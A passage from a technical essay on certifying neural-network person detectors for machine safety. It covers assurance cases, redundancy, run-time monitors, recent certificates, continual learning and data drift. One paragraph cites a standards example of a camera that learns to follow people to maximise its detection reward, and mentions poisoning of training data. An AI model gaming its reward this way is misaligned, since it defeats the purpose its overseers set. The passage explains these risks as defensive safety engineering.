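The second point is slightly overstated. Engineers can read every weight in a network, but they cannot tell from the weights how the network will behave. The distinction makes little practical difference to a reviewer.

CENELEC calls these challenges hard, meaning that we can't yet be confident that existing techniques, or those under development, can solve them. In ISO/IEC's terms, that comes close to putting machine learning in Class III. Yet ISO/IEC place a car's perception network and a warehouse robot's depth network in Class II because they consider suitable methods available. The applications may explain part of the difference, since a train carries hundreds of people and a warehouse robot moves slowly among a few. But the two groups also seem to disagree about how much the available methods can prove, and a camera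 manufacturer who calls his network Class II should expect an assessor to ask which group he agrees with.

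## What evidence a safety certificate could rest on

The camera's manufacturer needs an assessor to sign a safety certificate, however engineers classify the network's failure to detect a worker. Suppose the manufacturer submits the same camera three times, with the same weights and hardware, and changes only how it classifies these failures.

### One camera under three labels

If the network's misses are systematic failures, the assessor examines how the developers worked. The manufacturer provides the safety requirements, the rules for collecting and labelling pictures, and the records of training, testing and version control. The failure calculation has to cover only the sensor, the processor and the relay, not how often the network misses someone. Two manufacturers could therefore follow the same procedures equally well and both pass, even if the first network misses one approach in ten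 million and the second misses one in 1,000. At ten approaches an hour, the camera with the second network would fail dangerously once every 100 hours on average, which is 10,000 times the rate SIL 2 allows.

If the misses are random failures, the manufacturer has to show that their rate fits within the failure budget left over by the hardware, but does not have to explain any particular miss. The rate can mislead if people quote it without the conditions it was measured under. A rate measured in factories where everyone wears a yellow jacket is of little use to a buyer whose staff wear grey.

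Car makers may soon have to work with rates of this kind. *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (王, 2026) reports on a planned international standard for AI in cars, led jointly by Chinese and American experts. Li Bo, a researcher at China's automotive standards institute, says the limit for automated driving is one incident per 10,000 operating hours, which developers must divide among the AI subsystems in different scenarios. (This is ten times the upper limit of SIL 1, though an "incident" need not be a dangerous failure.) The division depends on the assumed mix of scenarios. For example, a car might fail ten times as often in rain, while the calculation assumes rain 5% of the time. In a city where it rains 30% of the time, that car will have about two and a half times as many incidents as calculated.

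If the misses are performance limits, the manufacturer has to describe the limits, search for the conditions that expose them, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. It does not have to find a fault or prevent every miss. A warning in the manual that the camera may not detect people in dark clothing accurately describes a limit, but it does not bound the risk. If people in dark clothing make 2% of the approaches and the camera misses one in 1,000 of those, dark clothing alone causes two misses per 100,000 approaches, which is 200 times what SIL 2 allows.

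| Label | What the manufacturer must show | What he may leave out | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic failure | Disciplined development, from requirements to version control | How often the network misses someone | Trusting the process without measuring performance |
| Random failure | A miss rate within the budget, at a stated confidence | Why any particular miss happened | Trusting the rate without its assumptions |
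| Performance limit | The known limits, a search for triggering conditions, an acceptable remaining risk | A fault behind each miss, or a cure for it | Accepting the limit without bounding its risk |

The camera is equally dangerous under all three labels, so a sensible assessor would require the same evidence under each, namely the development records, the measured rate and the conditions under which it was measured, and the known limits.

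### A saw that looks for hands

German assessors have already dealt with a machine much like this one, a circular saw with cameras above the table and a neural network that detects hands (IFA, 2024). When a hand comes too close, the saw lowers its blade beneath the table within a fraction of a second. No standard existed for such a system, so IFA, the research institute of the German accident insurers, wrote the requirements with the insurer for the wood and metal trades.

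The saw's manufacturer, Altendorf (2022), lists three conditions for the certificate. The system had to work at hand speeds of up to 2 metres per second, reach performance level c, and detect hands with "appropriate" reliability. Performance level c is a grade from ISO 13849, a machinery standard, and roughly corresponds to the stricter part of SIL 1. The assessors thus treated the control system's reliability separately from hand detection, for which Altendorf gives no figure. The speed condition also limits how many images the network can use. At 30 frames a second, a hand moving at 2 metres per second travels 33 centimetres in five frames.

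The saw passed as an assistance system, not as a protective device. For it to pass as a protective device, according to IFA, the manufacturer would have had to demonstrate that the system recognises all hands in every work situation, which nobody can do for machine learning. The ordinary blade guard therefore has to stay on.

Even SIL 4 tolerates some failures, but that tolerance is for equipment that breaks, so it does not make the demand to detect all hands too strict. Engineers expect a working light curtain to detect every object above its specified size, and no comparable specification exists for hands. A low enough measured miss rate could arguably replace such a specification, but IFA instead accepted the network's limit and used the guard to bound the risk. This works best if the guard and the network fail for unrelated reasons. Operators often adjust the guard wrongly, which is unrelated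 to whether the network recognises a hand, although some may take less care with the guard once they trust the camera.

### Tests tied to hazards

IFA's function tests varied skin colour, dirt on the skin, tattoos, lighting and the position of the hands. Each factor could plausibly cause the network to miss a hand, so the tests target specific dangerous weaknesses that a random sample of pictures might not reveal.

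Such tests are good at finding large weaknesses but can't easily prove that a failure rate is small. Four variants of each of the five factors give 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations, and testing each combination 30 times takes 30,720 tests. If the network passes them all, the testers can be 95% confident, for any one combination, that it misses fewer than one hand in ten. For the whole mix, the limit is about one in 10,000, provided that the combinations are equally common in use. The manufacturer of the cutting-machine camera would need both kinds of test, one to check whether it overlooks kneeling workers and the other to estimate how often it overlooks anyone.

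The US National Academies' expert report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes testing for coverage of the operating conditions, error rates, and learning failures such as reliance on the wrong feature. In one example, a system meant to tell bears from dogs relied on snow in the background.

### Building an assurance case

A safety argument needs more than test results. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from a British engineering institution, describes a gap between how developers build AI and conventional good practice. It proposes closing this gap with alternative safety arguments. Its ten "pillars of assurance" include hazard analysis, data, human factors and maintenance.

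Engineers call a structured argument of this kind an assurance case, or a safety case when it concerns safety. Adler and Kläs explain the structure in an article for KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation. The case starts with a claim, such as "the blade stops before anyone can reach it". A reasoning step derives the claim from premises, for example that the network detects anyone who approaches and that the relay cuts the power in time. Each premise becomes a claim with premises of its own, until the developers reach claims they can support directly with evidence. They also write down the assumptions behind each step, such as a minimum light level.

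Few machine builders use safety cases. *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications* (Wolny, Vock and colleagues, 2025) points out that none of IEC 61508, TR 5469 and TS 22440 considers them. ISO/PAS 8800 and the German rule VDE-AR-E 2842-61 make them a core concept.

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which researchers at the University of York published in 2021, is a popular method for building the part of the case that concerns a trained model. It combines reusable patterns of argument with a development process in six stages. For the camera, they would look like this:

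1. **Scoping.** The developers state the safety requirement for the whole machine, describe the factory, and decide which part of the requirement the network has to meet.
2. **Safety requirements.** They turn that part into requirements they can test. Some concern performance, such as how many frames may pass before the network detects a person. Others concern robustness, such as the range of light, clothing and posture.
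3. **Data.** They specify which pictures they need and how accurate the labels must be. Then they collect separate sets for training, for their own tests and for the final verification.
4. **Learning.** They train the network, record their choices and the reasons for them, and check the result against the requirements on their own test set.
5. **Verification.** People who are sufficiently independent of the developers test the network on the verification set, which the developers have not seen.
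6. **Deployment.** The developers install the network in the machine, test the two together, and show what happens when the network is wrong or the factory no longer matches the assumptions.

At each stage the developers produce evidence and an argument for why that evidence is enough. But they will not catch the missing raincoats unless somebody thinks of rain while writing the requirements.

The separate verification set prevents developers from selecting a network that did well by chance. Suppose a test lets an unsafe network pass one time in 20. If developers submit ten unsafe networks, each to a new test, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The assessor should therefore ask how many networks failed before this one passed.

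AMLAS does not define "sufficiently safe", as KAN's article points out. Wolny and colleagues report the related criticism that an argument of this type splits a claim about sufficient safety into claims about sufficiently good data and a sufficiently correct model, even though these depend on each other. Ten thousand pictures of kneeling workers may be enough for one network and too few for another, so an assessor cannot approve the data first and the model later.

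Adler and Kläs describe a proposal from ExamAI, a German research project, that handles the missing definition with two independent arguments. The first is meant to show that the developers chose the most effective combination of measures and reduced the risk as far as practicable. The second gives quantitative evidence that the reduction is enough. For the camera, the second argument would fail if a carefully developed network still missed one approach in 1,000. The first would fail if the manufacturer met the target but ignored an inexpensive lamp that would have prevented half the remaining misses.

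An assurance case can still be wrong, and Wolny and colleagues concede that the empirical evidence for the value of safety cases is weak. They also found no detailed published example for AI in machinery. Because of this uncertainty, they propose introducing a product in steps, starting with a few closely supervised units and allowing more only as field data confirm the assumptions. IFA similarly expects that users of the saw can gain experience with the network while the guard is still in place.

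### What a second network adds

A manufacturer whose network is not reliable enough might add a second and stop the blade if either detects a person. If each network misses one approach in 100 and their misses are independent, both miss the same approach once in 10,000. If the second network is a copy of the first and receives the same picture, it misses the same approaches, so the pair still misses one in 100.

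Between these extremes, the result depends on the correlation ρ between the two networks' errors. If each misses a share *p* of approaches, the share that both miss is

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.01, a correlation of only 0.01 already doubles the joint failures, to about one in 5,000.

Yan and colleagues' two ImageNet networks, with error rates of 30.24% and 30.29%, allow a rough measurement of ρ. Only the second was wrong on 6.44% of the images, so both were wrong on 30.29 − 6.44 = 23.85%, compared with about 9.2% if their errors had been independent. The correlation comes to

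(0.2385 − 0.0916) / 0.211 ≈ 0.70

where 0.0916 is the product of the two error rates and 0.211 is the variance of a yes-or-no quantity that is true about 30% of the time.

| Relation between the two channels | ρ | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Barely related | 0.01 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Half of the errors shared | 0.49 | 1 in 200 |
| As related as Yan and colleagues' two networks | 0.70 | 1 in 140 |
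| Identical copies with the same picture | 1 | 1 in 100 |

The 0.70 figure comes from networks that sort photographs into many categories and have a high error rate, so the correlation between two good person detectors could be higher or lower. The half-shared case follows from a result Lockfisch and colleagues cite for well-calibrated models. With either figure, a second training run reduces the miss rate by at most a factor of two, whereas a naive calculation would give a factor of 100.

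Training the networks separately does not make their errors independent, because some pictures are hard for every network of that kind. Let θ(*x*) be the probability that a newly trained network misses approach *x*. Two separately trained networks both miss it with probability θ(*x*)², and the average over all approaches is

E[θ²] = *p*² + Var(θ)

where Var(θ) measures how much the difficulty varies from one approach to another. Eckhardt and Lee derived this in 1985 for programs written by separate teams. Suppose that networks miss half of the hardest 1% of approaches and 0.5% of the rest. Each network then misses about one approach in 100 overall, but two of them miss the same one about once in 400.

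Adding a different kind of sensor helps more than adding another of the same kind, because it tends to miss different approaches. A worker in grey against a grey floor is almost invisible to a camera but not to a thermal sensor. If each sensor easily detects the approaches that are hard for the other, the pair can miss fewer approaches than it would if the sensors failed independently. But because either sensor can stop the blade, the pair also causes more needless stops than one sensor would.

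### Monitors that run with the model

A run-time monitor checks during operation whether the network's output can be trusted, and stops the machine if it can't. The simplest monitors check the equipment around the network. LUIS Technology's *World innovation*, a product page for a person-detecting camera on commercial vehicles and mobile machinery, lists a safe start-up, detection of dirt on the lens, an "alive check", a safety controller, and communication at ASIL B, the second-lowest of the four integrity grades for cars. These features are useful, but the network can still miss a kneeling worker even when the camera is clean, powered and correctly connected.

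One of the saw's checks does involve the network. When the operator switches the saw on, the network must detect both of his hands before the blade will start. This catches a blinded camera, as well as hands that the network fails to recognise because of gloves or tattoos. It provides little evidence that the network will detect a hand that enters the picture at an unusual angle an hour later.

Other monitors look for pictures that fall outside the approved operating conditions or differ from anything in the training data. The National Academies caution that these monitors also make mistakes, especially if they rely on machine learning too. Trained networks learn only the features they need for their task. If a network learned to tell people from boxes by their outline, it may represent a worker in a poncho much as it represents a covered pallet. A monitor that uses this internal representation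 will not flag him, so it fails when the network does. The calculation for two channels also applies here, and a light meter may be a better monitor than a second network because it has so little in common with the network being monitored.

A monitor must also raise few false alarms. At ten frames a second, it examines 36,000 frames an hour. A false alarm on one frame in 100,000 would stop the blade about every three hours, and the operators would soon want to switch the monitor off. A milder response can make false alarms more tolerable. The National Academies suggest that a vehicle should slow down when it cannot identify an object ahead, which also gives its sensors more time. A cutting machine could similarly slow its blade, provided that this makes it less dangerous.

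### Leaving the safety function to a simpler system

The network's misses matter much less if another system can stop the blade without relying on the network. ISO/IEC list this arrangement as an architectural measure, in which a supervision function keeps a system within safe limits. Braband and Schäbe also recommended it for developers who cannot calculate a failure probability.

Sonair's ultrasonic sensor is a candidate for such a channel. exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026) for the sensor gives its systematic capability as SC 2, enough for SIL 2, and lists its hardware failure rates separately. According to All About Industries' *Sonair unveils world's first safety-certified 3D ultrasonic sensor for robots*, the probability of dangerous failure is below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or 15% of the SIL 2 limit. exida also assessed the sensor against IEC 61496, the standard for protective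 sensing equipment.

That additional standard matters because neither a good design process nor a low failure rate guarantees that a sensor can detect a person. A specification for sensors that protect people, listed in BSI's *Safety of machinery*, therefore places special emphasis on dependable detection and defines tests for environmental influences. According to the specification, sensors in public places may also have to detect wheelchairs, walking sticks and infusion stands. The distinction between working correctly and detecting well enough thus predates the debate about neural networks, and assessors already have practice treating the two separately.

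With a conventional sensor guarding the blade, the network could still be used to slow the blade early when it detects someone approaching, so that the sensor seldom has to force an abrupt stop. The network may add stops but must never cancel one. If it could make the sensor ignore objects it classified as trolleys, misclassifying a worker would again leave the blade running with that worker in front of it, and the network would be back in the safety function.

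But many buyers want AI for that purpose. *NeuraSafe ochrání s pomocí AI životy na automatizovaných pracovištích*, in the Czech trade weekly Technický týdeník, criticizes laser barriers for stopping production when they detect a passing trolley or a drop of water. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl et al., 2026) likewise notes that conventional measures often restrict autonomous machines too much. A simple system can protect people if stopping for every object is acceptable, but not if material has to pass through the same opening as a worker's arm, because then somebody or something has to tell them apart.

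The arrangement also needs a safe state that a simple system can reach. A cutting machine can be stopped, since a stationary blade is unlikely to hurt anyone. A car in the fast lane of a motorway has no equivalent safe state, because braking hard for every uncertain object would itself cause accidents. In such cases the developers have to justify the network itself, or restrict where and how fast the vehicle may drive until a simpler system can keep it safe.

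### What recent certificates cover

Several companies announced AI certificates in 2025 and 2026, but many of these cover a company's processes rather than a particular model's performance. SGS's *Geely Auto Secures AI Safety Process Certification under ISO/PAS 8800:2024* (2025) describes the first certificate for a car manufacturer's AI safety processes. TÜV Rheinland (2026) certified the management processes of a development centre at Dongfeng, another Chinese car maker. TÜV SÜD audited the development of automatic emergency braking at Mobileye, a driver-assistance company, and confirmed that the process complies with ISO 21448, according to Gasgoo's *Mobileye Receives TÜV SÜD's First AEB Development and Testing Certificate* (2026).

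These certificates are worth having, but they are not evidence of how often a product misses pedestrians, and reading them that way is a mistake that the label "systematic" makes easy. The same is true of the Mobileye certificate, even though ISO 21448 is the standard for performance limits, because an assessor can examine how a company searches for those limits without certifying how often its product reaches them.

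*Synopsys Achieves First ISO/PAS 8800 Certification for AI-Driven Automotive Systems* (Cox, 2026) reports a certificate for a product. Synopsys supplies chip designs and design software, and such a component can meet its requirements without containing a trained model. A customer who runs a neural network on it would still have to show that the network detects people.

The closest match to the running example is a camera sensor from the Czech company Invanta. According to Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025), the sensor detects people in a critical zone, stops the machine within milliseconds, and meets SIL 1 under EN 61508, the European edition of IEC 61508. Technický týdeník names TÜV as the certifier. Neither account gives a detection rate or the conditions under which the certificate applies. At ten approaches an hour, the SIL 1 limit would allow one missed approach in a million.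 Seventy cameras in constant use could accumulate the 300,000 failure-free hours needed to support this claim in about six months, so measuring the rate is feasible at SIL 1. But a certificate that treated misses as systematic faults could also reach SIL 1 without a measured rate, so the buyer should ask whether the certificate rests on one.

The research institute Fraunhofer IKS is more pessimistic, stating in a white paper on detecting people in industry that technical and legal obstacles prevent the use of AI in safety-critical environments. Invanta's certificate suggests that this is too sweeping, at least for the lowest SIL, and so does a newer certificate for a driverless tractor that tows goods around ports and logistics yards. Browning (2026), in *Oxa autonomous tractor secures EU certification for AI safety*, reports that TÜV SÜD certified the tractor after assessing its perception,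 collision avoidance and cybersecurity. TÜV SÜD calls it the first machinery it has certified in which AI performs safety functions.

| Product or company | Announced | Assessor | What the certificate covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altendorf saw | May 2022 | BGHM, the wood and metal trades' insurer | The whole saw, with the network as an assistance system |
| Invanta camera | April 2025 | TÜV | A person-detecting sensor, SIL 1 |
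| Geely | August 2025 | SGS-TÜV Saar | AI safety processes, ISO/PAS 8800 |
| Synopsys | May 2026 | SGS-TÜV Saar | A product, ISO/PAS 8800 |
| Dongfeng | August 2026 | TÜV Rheinland | Management processes, ISO/PAS 8800 |
| Mobileye | October 2026 | TÜV SÜD | The development process for emergency braking, ISO 21448 |
| Oxa tractor | December 2026 | TÜV SÜD | Perception, collision avoidance and cybersecurity, EU Machinery Regulation |

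The tractor certificate goes further than the saw's, because the assessors accepted AI in the safety function itself. The tractor's task may be easier to justify than recognising people, because the tractor, like the warehouse robot, has to avoid obstacles of any kind.

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and will probably lead to more independent assessments. Wolny and colleagues read its explicit rule on machine learning as covering only systems that keep learning in use. The manufacturer of a person detector that does not keep learning may still need an independent assessment if there is no harmonised standard for the product. A harmonised standard is a European standard that gives a presumption of compliance with the law.

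A useful certificate for the cutting-machine camera could follow the layout of the one for Sonair's sensor, with separate entries for the design process and the hardware failure rate. It would also need an entry for detection, giving the highest miss rate consistent with the test results, the confidence level, and the light, clothing and postures for which that rate holds. It should also identify the network's exact weights. Altendorf's *HAND GUARD* (2026) describes a new generation of the saw's system, on sale since August 2025, with an expanded AI database that reduces unintended activations. A network can reduce unintended activations by becoming less sensitive to hands, so the test results for the old version do not show that the new one is as safe.

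## Systems that keep learning, and fixed systems in a changing environment

A certificate that identifies the exact weights of the camera's network covers only those weights. Some machine-learning systems keep changing their weights in use, which is called continual learning. In the 2019 mailing-list exchange, Hunter treated these systems as a separate problem. He wrote that learning is part of the design process if the developers finish it, validate the result and lock it. A system that continues to learn can acquire new systematic faults after its approval.

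The word "systematic" needs some defence here, because a fault that appears in service looks like a breakdown. Suppose the camera retrains itself every night on the day's pictures. If θₜ stands for its weights on day *t* and Dₜ for that day's pictures, then

θₜ₊₁ = U(θₜ, Dₜ)

where U is the update rule that the developers wrote. With the hardware and any random seed fixed, the same pictures in the same order always lead to the same weights. A miss on day 100 therefore has a deterministic cause, although that cause includes everything the camera has learned from since its installation.

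A technician could fix the camera by reloading its factory weights, just as they could fix a flipped bit. But the same bit is unlikely to flip again, whereas the learned fault will probably return when the camera receives similar pictures again. Only a change to the update rule or its data will prevent that, so the miss is a systematic failure.

### Whether learning is a modification

Under IEC 61508, somebody must request and authorise each change to safety software. Engineers must then analyse its impact, return to the earliest stage of development that it affects, repeat the verification from there, and record what they did. A camera that retrains every night would need this whole process each time, and the engineers could not complete even the first impact analysis, because nobody can tell in detail which correct answers retraining will make wrong.

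Each version is also replaced before testing can show that it meets SIL 2. At ten approaches an hour, a version that runs for one day guards the blade for 240 approaches. If none of those ends in a miss, the 3/*p* rule supports a miss rate of at most one in 80, at 95% confidence, whereas SIL 2 requires one in ten million. Pooling the records of a thousand cameras does not help, because each has learned from its own factory and they no longer run the same neural network.

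A defender of continual learning could argue that the nightly changes are not modifications, because the design is the update rule and the weights are variables, which every program changes as it runs. A thermostat, for example, stores a new temperature every few seconds, and engineers don't file a change request each time.

The comparison fails for most networks, because engineers can verify a thermostat for every temperature it might store, but they have not verified the camera for every set of weights its rule might produce. ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes how a model that keeps improving moves away from the behaviour engineers tested, which undermines the verification. The defender would be right, however, about a system whose developers had verified every state it can reach. Whether the approval already covers the values the weights can take therefore matters more than whether the weights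 change.

| Case | What counts as the design | Who changes it | How long the approval evidence lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | The weights, the configuration and the operating conditions | Nobody | As long as the factory resembles the one in the tests |
| Fixed model with approved updates | The current version, and any approved plan for producing the next | The manufacturer | Until the next version, except for what a comparison can carry over |
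| Adaptation within proven bounds | The update rule and the whole permitted range | The system, inside limits set by the manufacturer | As long as the assumptions of the proof hold |
| Unrestricted continual learning | The update rule and all the data it will ever meet | The system, and in effect whoever supplies its data | Until the next change of weights |

### Replacing one fixed model with another

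A manufacturer who retrains the network in the laboratory and sends out a new version has time for an assessment. The old evidence also keeps some of its value. Every approach that the new network misses is one that the old network either missed too or caught. So

*p*(new) ≤ *p*(old) + *r*

where *r* is the negative flip rate, here the share of approaches that only the new network misses. The manufacturer can measure *r* without putting anyone at risk, by letting the new network score the same pictures while the old one still controls the blade. Most disagreements will probably be needless stops that the new network avoids, so a person has to look at each one.

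This takes a long time at the stricter levels. Suppose the old network's evidence accounts for half the SIL 2 limit, leaving the other half, one approach in 20 million, for *r*. Showing with 95% confidence that *r* is no higher than this takes 60 million approaches without a new miss, or 250 days for a thousand cameras. At SIL 1 it takes 25 days. A manufacturer who relied on this evidence could update a SIL 1 camera monthly but a SIL 2 camera only about once a year.

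ISO/IEC call updating safety software a significant undertaking and want developers to consider the update procedure from the earliest stages of design. The procedure has its own hazards. The camera has to determine when it is safe to install new weights, presumably never while the blade is turning, and detect an update that failed halfway.

### Adaptation within proven bounds

Some adaptation needs no new approval because the developers can prove in advance that it does no harm. Suppose the camera keeps its weights but adjusts its threshold to the light, anywhere between 0.30 and 0.40. It stops the blade when the score reaches the threshold, so 0.40 is the least sensitive setting. Any worker missed at a lower threshold would also be missed at 0.40, so the miss rate measured at 0.40 is an upper limit for every permitted setting. This holds however badly the camera sets its threshold, although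 a poor setting may cause many needless stops.

Limits on the weights are harder to justify. The earlier rule, "stop if 2*h* + *c* is at least 20", gave a standing worker in dark clothes a score of 21. If both weights may shrink by a fraction *b*, his score can fall to 21(1 − *b*), which is at least 20 only if *b* is at most 1/21, or about 4.8%. A limit of 10% would therefore let the detector miss him. An engineer can check the worst combination of two weights by hand, but finding it for millions of weights and pictures is a research problem.

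Control engineers have long used a method that can bound some adaptive systems, the Liapunov function. It assigns a number to every state of a system, rather like stored energy, which is zero in the desired state and positive elsewhere. If the system's own motion can never raise this number, the system cannot stray far. Consider an aircraft controller with one adjustable weight. Let *e* be the difference between the aircraft's actual and intended motion, *w* the error in the weight, and φ a signal that the controller can measure. With positive constants *k* and γ, suppose that

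d*e*/d*t* = −*ke* + *w*φ

d*w*/d*t* = −γφ*e*

The second line is the learning rule. For *V* = *e*²/2 + *w*²/(2γ), the terms containing *w* cancel, leaving

d*V*/d*t* = −*ke*²

This is never positive, so *e* cannot exceed √(2*V*₀) however long the controller learns, where *V*₀ is the starting value of *V*.

The proof assumes that the first equation describes the aircraft completely. If a gust or an unknown effect adds a disturbance *d* to it, the result becomes −*ke*² + *ed*, which is positive whenever *e* lies between 0 and *d*/*k*. The weight can then drift from its correct value while the aircraft seems to fly well. Engineers therefore often add a hard limit on the weight or on its effect.

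### NASA's adaptive flight control

In his reply to Hunter, Ladkin recalled that about ten years earlier NASA had seen some hope of analysing static networks with Liapunov functions, but none of analysing networks that learn in flight. He added, however, that the networks that learned worked best, and gave NASA's work on propulsion-controlled aircraft as his example. In that programme's best-known flights, an F-15 in 1993 and an MD-11 airliner in 1995 landed using engine thrust alone. Those flights relied on conventional control laws, so a later experiment is more informative about learning.

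In the 2000s NASA flew a modified F-15, the NF-15B, with a neural network that adjusted its weights in flight to keep a damaged aircraft controllable. Conventional control laws ran on a computer with fourfold redundancy, and the network, on a separate processor, could only add corrections to them. A limiter between the two restricted how large those corrections were and how quickly they changed, so the network could not take over the controls even if it learned something absurd. The limiter could do this without checking whether the corrections were right.

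For one series of tests, the engineers simulated a jammed stabilator, one of the movable surfaces at the tail. Pilots flew in formation with another aircraft, both with and without the adaptation. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes reported for NASA in 2007 that adaptation generally improved the response in pitch, but made the aircraft prone to pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's movements reinforce each other.

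The bound on authority ruled out the drastic failures, but within it the aircraft still became better in one respect and worse in another. Such a bound is enough for safety only if every correction it permits is tolerable, and the developers have to establish that separately.

The camera also has no reliable error to learn from. The flight computer had one because it could compare the aircraft's motion with the intended motion many times a second. When the camera misses a worker, it receives no correction. If it learns from its own outputs, it will label the image "no person" and train on it that night, which makes the next miss more likely.

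### Unrestricted learning

ISO/IEC's table of classes and usage levels restricts AI to learning during development at the levels before D. At level D, the AI is isolated from the safety function, so it may also learn in use. That would allow the network that counts finished parts to keep learning, but not the scheduling program or the network that stops the blade.

This is a sensible rule for networks with no proven limits. At level D the developers do not need to predict what the network will learn, but they do have to check that the isolation holds whatever it learns. ISO/IEC warn about systems that learn by trying random actions while connected to a dangerous process. A learning program that experiments with the feed speed of the cutting machine is therefore not at level D, even if it never touches the stop circuit.

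ISO/IEC's main text is a little less strict than the table. It says that learning systems can deviate from their initial specification and are difficult to validate, and it calls for very careful consideration before they are used at levels A to C, but it does not ban them. This wording could allow the camera with an adjustable threshold. Read strictly, the table would exclude that camera if its adjustment counts as learning, even though its safety can be proved in three sentences.

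For anything less constrained, ISO/IEC's own examples support the table. In one, a sweeping camera earns a reward for detecting people. It learns to follow them because that yields constant detections, and it may miss critical events elsewhere. Nobody tampered with the camera, which became very good at the task its developers had actually set. The examples also include model poisoning, in which an attacker slips harmful pictures into the training data. To poison a fixed model, the attacker has to reach the developers' data before release, whereas a model that learns in use can learn from anyone who walks past the camera.

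### Drift in a fixed model

Freezing the weights avoids these problems, but the evidence used to approve the system can still become outdated. Suppose, with invented figures, that the camera misses one in 100 million approaches by people in bright clothing and one in 100,000 by people in dark clothing. When the assessor approves the system, people in dark clothing make 0.2% of approaches. The factory then changes its clothing supplier, and the new dark winter jackets raise that share to 40%.

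| | Dark clothing | Misses per approach | Misses per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| At approval | 0.2% | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| With the new jackets | 40% | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |

At first, the camera's network failed at a rate within the 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour that SIL 2 allows it after hardware failures are counted. The camera now misses people more than 130 times as often, a rate too high even for SIL 1, although nobody has modified it.

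ISO/IEC use the term "data drift" when the inputs in use differ from those in training. Their examples include seasonal changes, different lighting, a replacement sensor with a different bias voltage, and training data that never matched the application. The last of these is better described as a defect present from the start, since nothing has drifted, and a manufacturer should not be able to blame the passage of time for data it failed to collect.

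In concept drift, the correct answers change. ISO/IEC give the example of a system that judges how close an operator may safely come to a machine. If the machine then runs faster, the old safety margin is too small, even though the measured distances have not changed. (ISO/IEC's definition also includes a change in the inputs, which does not fit this example.) If the cutting machine's blade takes 0.3 seconds to stop, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers about half a metre in that time, so the blade may keep running when the camera shows a worker one metre away. With a heavier blade that takes 0.8 seconds to stop, the person covers 1.28 metres, so the blade must now stop when the camera shows the same image.

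### Whether failures from drift are systematic

The failures to detect workers in the new jackets are systematic under the replacement test, because a new camera with the same weights would miss those workers just as often. A maintenance department might well record the failures as wear, since their rate rises with time. But the network would have missed the same pictures on the day of its approval, so the fault was already present then, and the new jackets only made its triggering condition common.

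The network's output was correct at approval and became wrong when the heavier blade was fitted. The camera had no latent fault, unless its inability to detect a new blade counts as one. Whoever fitted the blade modified the machine and should have analysed the effect on the safety function. The failure is still systematic, but its cause lies in the modification procedure rather than in a mistake by the network's developers, and retraining the network would not correct that procedure.

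Some drift is caused by hardware wear. If the image sensor ages until its images are too dim for the network, a new sensor of the same type restores the function, and the failure is a random hardware failure. If the technician instead fits a different type and the network fails on its images, that failure is systematic. An investigator who sees only a rising miss rate cannot tell these cases apart, so describing the symptom as "drift" does not establish whether the failure is random or systematic.

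Counting misses is also a poor way to discover drift. At the new rate the camera misses one approach in 250,000, or about one every three years at one machine. People in dark clothing used to make one approach every two days and now make 96 of the 240 approaches each day. A monitor that tracks the inputs could raise the alarm on the first day, provided that the developers thought of tracking clothing or something that varies with it. It would not detect the heavier blade, because the pictures have not changed, so the factory also needs a rule that nobody alters the machine without checking the camera.

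Drift is the best argument for letting safety systems keep learning, since a fixed network cannot adapt when the factory changes. But the camera in the winter jacket example cannot reliably detect when it is missing people. An alarm followed by an approved update is slower than continuous learning but much easier to justify. Until the update arrives, the factory can return to bright jackets or run the machine with a fixed guard.

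### Change control plans for medical devices

US law already has a route for approving updates in advance, though only for medical devices. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, removes this requirement for changes that follow a "predetermined change control plan" that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has already approved or cleared.

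FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends what a plan for an AI device should contain: the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop and test them against acceptance criteria fixed in advance, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Unlike section 515C, the guidance is not binding. FDA reissued it under the same title on August 18, 2025, according to National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025).

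The guidance covers both changes that software makes automatically, which FDA calls continuous learning, and changes that people review. Healthcare Dive reports that a plan should specify which kind of change it includes, and whether every device will receive the same change or each will adapt to its own hospital or patients. Local adaptation is much harder to support with evidence because records from the different devices cannot be pooled, as with a thousand separately trained cameras.

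The FDA has to find the device, including each planned change, safe and effective or substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A system with unrestricted learning could hardly qualify, because its manufacturer cannot list the changes. A plan therefore suits approved updates and adaptation within set limits. For the camera, it might allow retraining on new pictures from the same kind of factory, provided the new network passes every hazard test and the comparison with its predecessor. If the new network fails, the old version stays in use.

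A change that departs from the plan will probably need a new application, and a manufacturer who makes it without one may be selling an adulterated and misbranded device, which FDA can have seized. Many devices reach the US market by showing equivalence to an earlier one. If the earlier device had a plan, the comparison must use the version from before the planned changes, because otherwise each generation could be slightly worse than the last and still count as equivalent.

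A plan of this kind would fit IEC 61508 fairly well, because engineers would do the impact analysis for a whole class of changes before making the first one. The effects of retraining would still be hard to predict, so the plan relies instead on a test that every new version has to pass, and it is only as good as that test.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

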